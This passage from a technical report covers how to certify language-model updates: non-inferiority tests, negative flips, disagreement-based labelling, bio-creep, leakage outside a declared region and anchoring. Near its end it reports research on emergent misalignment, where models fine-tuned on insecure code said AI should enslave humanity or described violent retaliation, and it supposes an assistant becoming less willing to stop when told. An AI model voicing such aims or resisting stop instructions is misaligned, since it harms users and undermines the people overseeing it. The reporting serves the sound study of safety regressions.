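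Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show that the two release rules differ by a single sign. Let $\hat D$ be the measured change in a score where higher is better, $\sigma$ its standard error, $z$ the usual multiplier and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance:

$$\text{no detected harm: } \hat D + z\sigma \geq -\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{non-inferiority: } \hat D - z\sigma \geq -\varepsilon$$

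More noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. In one example, the new version is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The new version would pass the no-detected-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

A provider that approves an update whenever its tests detect no harm gains by testing less, because smaller tests are less likely to detect harm. Anyone reading a claim that an update caused no significant regression should ask for the confidence interval, or at least the smallest drift the test could have detected.

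### Negative flips

A new version can score higher on average and still fail on requests that the old one handled correctly. Engineers call each such case a *negative flip*. If the old version got 90 of 100 prompts right and the new one gets 92, the update may have fixed two and broken none, or fixed eight and broken six. An update that breaks six is riskier for a deployer whose product relies on what the old version got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that any negative flip can disrupt the software that processes the model's output.

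*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu studied real updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the five main comparisons, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. Yet on HumanEval, where the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

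Sheng and Lu took one answer per prompt at temperature zero, so random sampling didn't cause these flips. At ordinary settings it would cause many, so a deployer should run a null test by comparing two runs of the old version on the same prompts, then subtract the number of flips between those runs from the number between the old and new versions.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict which requests an update would break, using signals such as the new model's confidence and the shift in its probabilities. No signal worked best for every task and update. On one multiple-choice test, confidence identified newly wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

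Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. On one programming test, for a Gemma update, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On another test, for a Llama update, it repaired 31% but brought no clear gain, because the old model also failed some requests that the new one would have got right. They picked the signals after seeing the results, and most of these signals require access to the model's internals, which deployers of closed models don't have.

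For behaviours such as refusal, counting changed outcomes may be more practical. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring how often two consecutive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Some changes may be improvements, so a high count is not in itself a failure, but people can inspect the requests whose outcomes changed. The count misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

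### Labelling only the disagreements

Prompts that both versions pass or both fail don't affect $d$. If an update breaks a share $b$ of the results and fixes a share $c$, then $d = b - c$. If half of each version's failures are on prompts that the other also fails, then $b$ and $c$ are both 1%, and about 310 shared prompts are enough instead of 600 per version.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the same fact to reduce the number of answers that people must label. The method, called DISCERN, has four steps:

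1. Run both versions on the same live traffic and record the share $\rho$ of inputs on which their outputs disagree. Nobody needs to know the right answers for this.
2. The error rate can't have risen by more than $\rho$. If an upper confidence bound on $\rho$ is below the margin, certify the update without any labels.
3. Otherwise, have people label a random sample of the disagreements, and give each label a weight of one over its chance of selection.
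4. Certify the update once the upper bound on $d$ is below the margin, or raise an alarm once the lower bound is above zero. Both bounds are anytime-valid, so the deployer can check them after every label.

Balachandran proves that the number of labels DISCERN needs grows with $\rho^2/M^2$, where $\rho$ is the share of inputs on which the versions disagree, compared with $\rho/M^2$ for a method that doesn't use information about disagreements. If the versions disagree on 5% of inputs, DISCERN needs roughly a twentieth as many labels. An AI judge can choose which disagreements people label, and a bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result, as long as every disagreement has some chance of being chosen. The choice must not depend on whether the answer was right, so labelling answers because users complained about them would break the guarantee.

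The trials covered 785 pairs of old and new models, mostly small classifiers. The main tests used a margin of one point. DISCERN certified 56% of the acceptable updates without any labels. In the 163 audits of acceptable updates with more than 1% disagreement, it used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled all the traffic. It caught 651 of 660 regressions of two points or more within 5,000 inputs and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

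Compressing a classifier by halving the rank of its weights shows why the disagreement rate alone is not enough. In these trials, the compressed classifiers disagreed with the originals on 15% of inputs and were typically 14 points less accurate, while quantization caused almost no disagreement or harm, although both look like routine efficiency changes.

DISCERN's main limitation for language models is that it requires two identical outputs to be equally good or bad, and it saves labels only if identical outputs are common. The language models it tested, 70 pairs with up to 1.4 billion weights, sorted texts into categories. Two versions of a chat assistant almost never write the same answer, so $\rho$ would be close to 100% and the method would save few labels. Balachandran says the guarantee does not cover open-ended answers scored by a judge. The method could suit an agent that chooses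 from a short list of actions, such as approving or blocking a payment.

The method also requires both versions to run at once, so it can't be used after a silent update has replaced the old one. The inputs must come from a stable population. In a trial with sudden bursts of different inputs, the 95% confidence bounds failed to contain the average true change in 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs lowered the failure rate to 6.5%, measured over these shorter periods.

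### Testing each slice, with the old version as fallback

A new version can pass overall and still do worse than the old one on one *slice* of the data, such as a language, topic or group of users. Zhang and colleagues release a new version only if it passes a non-inferiority test on every slice.

They simulated an update with 32 slices and 512 test results in each. Thirty-one slices had improved, and one had lost 0.022 on its score, just over the tolerance of 0.02. The no-detected-harm rule released this update in 99.7% of 20,000 trials, and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%. Few users would have noticed the extra loss of 0.002, but adding slices had made the no-detected-harm rule worse. With a single slice, it had released the bad update 93% of the time. With more slices, the rule divided its permitted 5% false-alarm rate among them, which made harm in any one slice harder to detect.

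The non-inferiority rule needs no such division. If one slice has truly lost too much, the update can be released only if that slice passes its test by mistake, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, good updates pass less often, because every slice has to pass. If the deployer tests eight languages with 600 prompts each, and the new version is exactly as good as the old one in all of them, the chance that all eight pass is only about 17%. Raising it to 80% would take about 1,250 prompts per language.

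In their only test on real data, Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejected every proposed update and kept the old network, even when the update had better average accuracy. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, updated them and tried to certify the updates for each digit with a tolerance of 3 points. With about 36 images per digit, their formula subtracted 41 points from each measured change to allow for chance. An update that exactly matched the old network would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass. The formula makes very few assumptions about the data, and one that subtracted less would need fewer images.

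The fallback helps only if the old version is itself acceptable and still available.

When an update fails, developers may be tempted to adjust the model and test it again on the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate versions, all slightly beyond the tolerance. When any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test could be released, a harmful one got through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3%. Developers can also choose a candidate using one set of prompts and test it on a fresh set, which they replace for every new attempt.

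### Compatibility gates for deployers

Chishti and colleagues turn these comparisons into a routine for companies that build on someone else's model. Each company writes *production contracts*, which are measurable requirements for its own product, and groups its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do. A *compatibility gate* then compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the new version if any group falls short. In their example, over 95% of answers involving complex database code must pass, and so must some mandatory tests.

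After a failure, the deployer can rewrite its prompts, change the surrounding workflow or switch to a fallback, then test again. The separate groups were useful in the small trial, where database and login code stayed mostly stable across Claude versions while the formatting of structured data changed much more.

The thresholds are the weak point, because Chishti and colleagues chose them by intuition and applied them to the measured rates. In a group of 25 answers, a pass rate above 95% allows at most one failure. A version with a true pass rate of 90% would meet that threshold in 27% of tests. The rule of no security violations is weaker still, since 25 answers without a violation are consistent with a violation rate as high as 11%. Applying each threshold to a confidence bound would fix this, but the deployer would need many more prompts.

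Other gates handle uncertainty differently. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), designed for products that look up documents before answering, adds manual review as an outcome between passing and blocking. Its statistical check estimates the probability of a relevant decline (3 points by default), then blocks the release if that probability reaches 80% and sends it for manual review if it reaches 50%. An update with a 45% chance of such a decline would therefore pass, which is too lenient for a safety behaviour. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that helps to train its own successors, counts a check that nobody has run as failed. Any gate could use this stricter rule.

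### What a tight tolerance costs

A stricter margin blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If the deployer cut its margin from 2 points to half a point and still used 600 prompts per version, it would have an 85% chance of rejecting a new version that was as good as the old one. To restore the 80% chance of passing, it would need about 9,700 prompts per version.

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, measured this downside in a simulated lender. The lender's software flags customers for compliance checks, and the rule for flagging them changes partway through each run. A program then proposes edits to the software, and a gate accepts an edit if it significantly reduces errors and limits negative flips to 0.5% of the results that were right before.

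When the rule changed most drastically, the gate rejected the exactly correct edit 24 times, and the software recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. It wrongly flagged an average of 18% of the customers it should have cleared. With a 1% tolerance, the software recovered in all 10 runs and wrongly flagged only 2%. The gate accepted no harmful edit at either setting.

The correct edit failed because of noise. The simulation reversed 2% of all results at random, so the old software was right by accident about some customers it should have got wrong. Suppose the correct edit changes the result for a fifth of all customers. About 2% of those customers' results had been right by accident and will now be wrong. They make up about 0.5% of all the results that were right before, which is the whole tolerance. Akhtyamov suggests setting the tolerance according to the noise expected in the cases an edit affects.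 A deployer could estimate that noise with a null test.

This doesn't show that looser tolerances are safe. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the simulation couldn't measure how much protection a tighter tolerance gives, because no harmful edit got through at either setting. The simulation also used simple programs in place of language models. The evidence for having a gate at all is stronger. When the same system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, 309 of the 550 edits it accepted were harmful. In over half of the runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

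The gate also needed labels that followed the new rule. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including 470 that were exactly correct. This is another reason to regrade saved answers after the specification changes.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose each of ten updates raises the assistant's harmful rate by half a percentage point. Each increase is well within the 2-point margin, so each update will pass a large enough test. After the tenth, the rate has gone from 2% to 7%, far above the 4% limit. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, and that one was slightly worse than the one before.

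In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for software that diagnoses disease. They tracked sensitivity, the share of sick people the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved. In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the next update reversed which measure improved. Each update was therefore acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

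When Feng and colleagues tested each update only against the latest approved version, specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. When they tested against the original version instead, specificity stayed at 0.778 and sensitivity at 0.779.

Comparing each update with a fixed original is therefore the main protection against bio-creep. In the running example, a test against the version accepted in June would stop the fourth update about 95% of the time, because by then the total loss would equal the margin. The certificates in the next section, which limit change outside an update's declared region, also bound the total.

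But comparing each proposed version with a fixed original does little to protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved for a long stretch and then alternately declined and improved. The original had a specificity of only 0.697, so almost any version passed. Testing against the original ended with a specificity of 0.749, while testing against the latest approved version ended with 0.801.

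Feng and colleagues' remedy is to test each update against every version approved so far and to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a recent period (0.2 per 15 time steps in the simulations). Under this policy, specificity stayed at 0.781 in the first simulation and reached 0.799 in the second. However, the policy was slower to approve real improvements. When every proposal was much better than the last, average specificity over the whole period was 0.753, compared with 0.770 when updates were tested only against the latest version.

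A deployer can get most of this protection by comparing each update with both the original and the best version it has accepted since. If a later version cut harmful help to 1%, comparing updates with June's version alone would let the rate climb most of the way back to 4%. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, a limit on the total losses the deployer accepts. *BRIDGE* (2026), which tested a gate on clinical data, requires an update to improve on the current model. This rules out small losses but would also block a cheaper version that was equally good.

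Limiting the chance of a wrong verdict doesn't limit the total loss. Balachandran gives each new audit a smaller share of a fixed error budget, which keeps the chance of any false verdict in an endless series of updates below a chosen level, and describes this as controlling bio-creep. But if ten updates each lose half a point, the audits can correctly certify that each loss is within a 2-point margin, and the assistant still ends up 5 points worse.

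These policies also depend on the test data staying comparable. When Feng and colleagues made the patient population change so that different versions looked better at different times, their policy approved bad updates and ended with a specificity of 0.632, while the original version would have scored 0.772. A fixed test battery avoids changes in the test data, but may slowly become less like real use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that uses recent results to adjust how readily it approves updates. The software can also decline to give a prediction, which counts as a fixed amount of harm. Average harm then stays below that amount plus a chosen margin, even if many proposed updates are bad, as long as the population changes gradually.

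## Checking that an update changed only what it was declared to change

Most updates have a stated purpose, such as teaching a model more medicine or correcting some facts. If the provider declares that purpose in advance, others can later check whether the update changed anything else. US and EU law both let companies make some changes to AI products without a new review if they declared the changes beforehand.

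### Changes approved in advance

In the US, a company that significantly changes a medical device generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises these devices. A law passed in December 2022 allows an exception. The company can include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application, and once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that plans for AI-enabled devices have three parts:

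- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the company can test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients can qualify. A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new application, and selling the changed device without one can be illegal. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025.

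Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its makers also checked that it was non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

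The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks them against the Act's requirements. They must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". But under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not substantial if the provider had already determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

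The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that engineers retrain and then swap in for the old one, which is how providers usually update language models. The American plans can cover both kinds of update. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out.

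The exemption has little practical effect yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Neither the American nor the European rule covers an ordinary chat assistant, although CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can become high-risk when someone uses it for a new purpose.

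Both rules rely on evidence that an update changed only what it was declared to change. Tests like Fibresolve's show that a new version still works well enough, but they don't show where its answers changed.

### Declaring a region of inputs

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to measure this for language models:

1. Before training, the developer chooses a region $E$ of inputs that the update should affect, such as medical questions. A fixed rule, or an AI judge with a fixed description, decides which inputs belong to it.
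2. The developer publishes a *hash* of this definition, a short code computed from its text. Any change to the text would change the code, so the developer can't secretly redraw the region later.
3. After training, the tester runs the old and new versions on the same sample of traffic and records each version's decision, such as which option it picks.
4. The tester counts how often the decisions differ on inputs outside $E$. This share is the *leakage*, $\lambda$.
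5. The tester certifies the update once an upper confidence bound on the leakage is below the tolerance ε.

Nobody has to label the right answers, because the test only compares the two versions.

If $m$ is the share of traffic inside the region and $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is the share of decisions that change there, the share of all decisions that change is

$$\phi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda$$

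A limit on total change can reject a useful update just for making the changes it was meant to make. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, medical questions made up 18.4% of the traffic, and a medical update changed 22.1% of the decisions on them. Those changes amount to 4.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit would reject the update even if it changed nothing else. A 5% limit would allow the medical changes, but it would also pass an update that changed 6.1% of the non-medical decisions and none of the medical ones. For the same reason, DISCERN, the method from the previous section that has people label only disagreements, can't certify an update like the medical one without labels.

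A certificate should state the region's size, $m$, as well as the leakage, because the leakage is zero for a region that contains every possible input, or for one that the developer draws around the changed decisions after training. The developer should also commit to the tolerance in advance. Usama and Qadir left the tolerance out of their hashes, so they had to use a stricter error level in some tests to compensate.

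### How many inputs a certificate takes

The confidence bound is anytime-valid, so the tester can stop as soon as it is low enough. If the first $n$ inputs outside the region show no changed decisions, the tester can certify the update when

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq \frac{\alpha}{n+1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of certifying an update that leaks more than ε. For 2% leakage and a 5% risk, this takes 451 inputs. Without the $n+1$, the formula is the one behind the rule of three and gives 149. The extra factor is the cost of a bound that works for every tolerance at once. A test designed for a single tolerance needs 172.

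A little leakage makes certification much slower. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, an update that leaked 1% typically took 2,340 inputs to certify against a 2% limit, and one that leaked 1.5% took 10,350. The inputs don't need labels, so the main expense is running both models.

Even an unchanged model appears to leak, because rounding differences between batches can flip a close decision. In a null test, Usama and Qadir reran two unchanged models with a different batch size, and 0.71% of decisions changed for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama 3.1 8B. This *re-batching floor* is the lowest leakage that anyone can certify without making the server's arithmetic more consistent.

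### Where the changes went

Usama and Qadir tested updates on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven sources, including medicine, law, science and news. Each model's decision was the option letter it gave the highest probability. Three of the updates used LoRA to train on 2,000 examples each. Two taught the model to answer medical and legal questions, and the third taught it a company policy of filing science and technology news under business.

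| Update | Share of traffic in the region | Decisions changed inside | Leakage | Share of all changes that were inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama, policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

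Across all runs of these updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. For the medical and legal updates, this did not show up in average accuracy, which moved by at most 1.3 points outside the declared regions even though 7% to 13% of decisions there went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Qwen's medical update raised accuracy on decisions outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points. It corrected about 4.4% of these decisions, made about 3.3% wrong that had been right, and replaced one wrong answer with another in about 2.2%. The update would probably pass an accuracy test, and the test would not reveal the new errors.

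With the policy update, however, accuracy outside its region fell by about 11 points on both models. This was partly because the news questions in the training data happened to always list business as option C and science and technology as option D, so the model could learn to answer C in place of D without learning anything about news. Of the decisions that changed outside the region, 82% to 84% switched to C and none switched to D.

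Shuffling the options in the training examples removed the loss of accuracy and kept the intended change. Leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, but remained far above the floor.

To avoid leakage, a developer has to change the training itself, because describing the update's scope more carefully isn't enough. Usama and Qadir had an AI judge rate how well each input fitted the scope, but these ratings were little better than guessing at predicting which decisions would change outside the declared region. A short trial run of the training predicted them much better, with an AUC of 0.85 or more in seven of eight cases. Even then, keeping leakage to 5% would have required declaring 19% to 40% of all traffic in scope, which is too much for a narrow update.

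### Why leakage follows KL divergence

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of their updates, using several training methods. Leakage closely followed the *KL divergence* between the old and new versions on inputs outside the region. If the old version gives each option $y$ a probability $p_0(y)$ and the new one gives it $p_1(y)$, this is

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_y p_0(y)\,\ln\frac{p_0(y)}{p_1(y)}$$

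The measure is zero when the two versions have identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Its rank correlation with leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean that it ranked all the variants in the same order as leakage did.

The link has a mathematical basis. Let $g$ be the gap between the old version's two likeliest options. For the decision to change, another option must overtake the first, so their two probabilities must move by at least $g$ in total. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then implies that

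$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) \geq \frac{g^2}{2}$$

If the old version's top two options are at 50% and 48%, a divergence of 0.0002 may be enough to change the decision. If they are at 90% and 5%, changing the decision takes a divergence of at least 0.36. The medical and legal updates changed 50% to 60% of the decisions that had been nearly tied, but at most 0.4% of the most confident ones.

Before the audit, a developer can use the inequality to estimate the share of inputs, in a separate sample, whose divergence is large enough for the decision to change. This share was below 10% for 99 of the variants, and 93 of those later leaked less than 5%.

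### Anchoring

Since leakage follows the divergence outside the region, training can penalise that divergence directly. *Anchoring* adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \beta \times \text{average KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1)$$

The average is over ordinary prompts from outside the region. These prompts need no labels, because the old version's probabilities are the target. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new version to the old one's decisions, and it is 1 in the table. The intended gain there is the rise in accuracy for the medical and legal updates, and the rise in correctly refiled articles for the policy update.

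| Update | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored | Intended gain, ordinary training | Intended gain, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

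The policy figures overstate the benefit of anchoring, because part of the improvement came from removing the shortcut about answer letters. Anchoring still cut the policy update's leakage to about a quarter of its level with the shuffled training.

No LoRA update received even a 5% certificate without anchoring. With anchoring, all six received one after 200 to 1,750 inputs, although some needed a $\beta$ of 10. The result held when Usama and Qadir retrained the models and tested them on questions they had set aside. It also held for models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, but anchored versions of Mistral 7B usually failed.

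Simpler remedies worked less well. Applying only a quarter of the weight change kept the policy update's leakage between 4.4% and 7.5%, but the share of articles it refiled rose by only 36 to 45 percentage points instead of 83. Penalising divergence on the training prompts either left too much leakage or, at a higher weight, removed almost all of the policy change, because those are the inputs the update is supposed to affect.

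Anchoring can reduce the intended gain. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, Qwen gained 2.8 points with ordinary training and only 1.5 to 2.2 with anchoring. The anchor prompts must also have the same format as the prompts on which behaviour should stay the same. Penalising divergence on general chat text left 8.4% to 30.0% leakage on multiple-choice questions. When training adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set, anchoring worked only if the training steps were very small.

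A provider can avoid leakage without anchoring by sending inputs inside the region to the new version and the rest to the old one. Usama and Qadir tried using an AI judge to sort the inputs, but it recognised only 63% to 77% of those inside the region, so 10% to 25% of the intended change was lost. The provider would also have to keep running both versions.

### Drift across a series of updates

Certificates for successive updates can be added up. Suppose a model has gone through $T$ updates, each with its own declared region, and an input is outside all of them. If the latest version's decision on that input differs from the original's, at least one update must have changed it, and that change counted as leakage at the time. The share of traffic that is outside every region and has a different decision from the original is therefore at most

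$$\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T$$

where $\ell_t$ is the share of all traffic on which update $t$ leaked. This limits bio-creep, the build-up of small losses, but only outside the declared regions.

With 5% certificates, the limit reaches 100% and becomes useless after twenty updates, which takes under five months if the provider updates weekly. If earlier audits on the same traffic influenced which versions the provider released, it needs fresh traffic for each audit or a stricter error level.

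Usama and Qadir applied four updates in a row to each model: medical, legal, policy and a set of edited facts. Anchoring reduced drift outside all the regions from 19.0% to 4.3% on Qwen and from 41.1% to 5.8% on Llama. Adding up the anchored certificates gave upper limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, much looser than the 5.2% and 6.8% from comparing the last version directly with the original.

### Good changes, hidden subgroups and free text

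Leakage includes improvements outside the declared region. When Qwen's medical update raised accuracy in other subjects, the corrected answers counted as leakage. Anchoring removes such gains along with the damage. A safety fix could fail the check for the same reason if it also taught the model to refuse dangerous requests that nobody had listed. Harm inside the declared region doesn't count as leakage, so a certified update is not necessarily safe.

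A low average can also hide a subgroup in which the update changed most answers. Usama and Qadir trained models on 400 false facts that contradicted the models' existing answers. The models learned to avoid their old answers everywhere, and Qwen's accuracy outside the region meant to change fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing. Anchoring reduced overall leakage to 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama, but the anchored models still changed 89% to 90% of their decisions on questions about entities related to the edited ones.

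This is a serious weakness for safety behaviours, because dangerous requests are usually a small part of traffic. Suppose 1% of the requests to the deployer's assistant ask for help with fraud. An update could reverse the assistant's decision on every one of them and still qualify for a 2% certificate. The deployer should therefore certify fraud requests separately, with "helps" and "refuses" as the possible decisions. The assistant's harmful rate is 2% and the limit is 4%, so the certificate's tolerance can be at most 2%. A 5% tolerance would allow the harmful rate to reach 7%.

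Anchoring on multiple-choice questions may not protect refusals. In a test with 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of decisions to refuse, compared with a floor of 0.3% to 1.0%. Anchoring made no measurable difference.

The re-batching floor, the rate at which a model's answers change when only the batch size changes, rises sharply as answers get longer. The table shows this rate for Qwen and Llama.

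| Kind of answer | Share that changed |
|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.71% to 0.95% |
| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Refusal of an unsafe prompt | 0.3% to 1.0% |
| Final answer to a maths problem | 4.0% to 6.8% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6% to 5.2% |
| Open-ended chat response | 11% to 21% |

For chat responses, an AI judge counted only substantive changes, such as different facts or recommendations, but Usama and Qadir didn't check its error rate against human judgements. Updates without anchoring changed 40% to 51% of the responses. Anchored updates changed 23% to 25% on Qwen, barely more than re-batching did, and 28% to 36% on Llama. None of the updates could qualify for even a 10% certificate, because the unchanged models couldn't have qualified either.

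The experiments also used benchmark questions instead of real traffic, and each update had a single narrow purpose. A large commercial update usually changes many abilities at once, so its provider might have to declare a region so big that the certificate would mean little.

To certify chat, Usama and Qadir suggest using serving software whose results don't depend on batch size, certifying only the change above the floor, or reducing each response to a simple decision. The last option suits refusals, where the floor is already low, but it would miss a model that still answers the same requests but gives worse advice.

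## Judging whether a detected change is harmful

An alarm shows only that a measurement has changed. To decide whether the change is harmful, people have to reproduce it, find which behaviours and prompts it affects, read the model's answers, compare them with the purpose of the update and estimate the damage. They also need to test behaviours that the update was not meant to affect, because training on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on others.

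### Reproducing and locating the change

The deployer should measure the change again with new answers. The day that set off the alarm had an unusually high count, so it probably overstates the underlying rate. Suppose the deployer in the running example finds 11 harmful answers among a day's 200, when about 4 is normal. It can send a week's 1,400 prompts at once and count only the new answers. A model still at the normal 2% rate would give about 28 harmful answers, and one at the 4% limit about 56. If the deployer counts 42 or more as a harmful change, it will misjudge either model less than 3% of the time. It should also rescore some saved answers from before the alarm, in case the scorer has changed.

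The next step is to split the results by topic, because harm often rises unevenly. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary datasets, then tested them with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. In both models and with every ordinary dataset, safety fell more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories.

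Splitting the results by topic also creates false alarms, just as running many charts does, so the deployer should use half of the answers to find suspicious topics and the other half to check them.

### Reading the answers

A failure rate doesn't show how the answers changed, so someone should read pairs of old and new answers to the same prompts, in random order and without knowing which version produced each answer.

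An AI model can compare far more pairs of answers than a person can. It can read a sample of pairs and list the differences it notices, such as "the new version gives more specific instructions". It then gets fresh pairs and picks the answer in each that better fits the description. If it picks the new version in about 100 of 200 pairs, the difference is probably imaginary, but if it does so in 130, the difference is almost certainly real. A null test shows how often the tool finds differences where none exist.

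The tool helps people describe a change but not judge it, because it lists harmless style changes alongside harmful changes. Like a small set of tests, it will also miss most rare failures.

### Purpose and severity

An update's stated purpose can explain a change without excusing it. If a provider announces that its model will now explain scams in more detail so that people can recognise them, a rise in help with fraud is a predictable side effect, but it still counts against the deployer's 4% limit. A change unrelated to the stated purpose deserves more investigation even when it is small, because nobody planned it and probably nobody tested for it. If such a change falls outside the declared region, it is leakage, though it can be an improvement.

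The deployer can estimate severity by putting the new rate into the expected-harm formula, but the harm done by each answer may also have changed. Suppose the rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 3%. With 500 requests a month, that means 15 harmful answers instead of 10, and the deployer's staff can deal with 20, or 4%. If the old answers were vague and the new ones contain working instructions, each new answer might do twice as much harm. Counting the harm from one old answer as one unit, the expected harm would then be 30 units a month, well above what the deployer accepts, even though the rate is still below 4%.

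Most scorers don't measure how much damage an answer could do. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own scores, which reflect whether an answer contains prohibited content.

### Why spread matters

If an update makes a model worse on one topic, the provider can often contain the damage with a filter or some extra training. If several unrelated behaviours get worse, the update has probably changed something more general, and behaviours that nobody tested may be worse too. Suppose a deployer finds that an update has made its assistant both more helpful to fraudsters and less willing to stop when told. The deployer should then trust its other test results less, including those from before the update.

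Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known example in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Since the educational version also contained flaws, the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

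The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### How common is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

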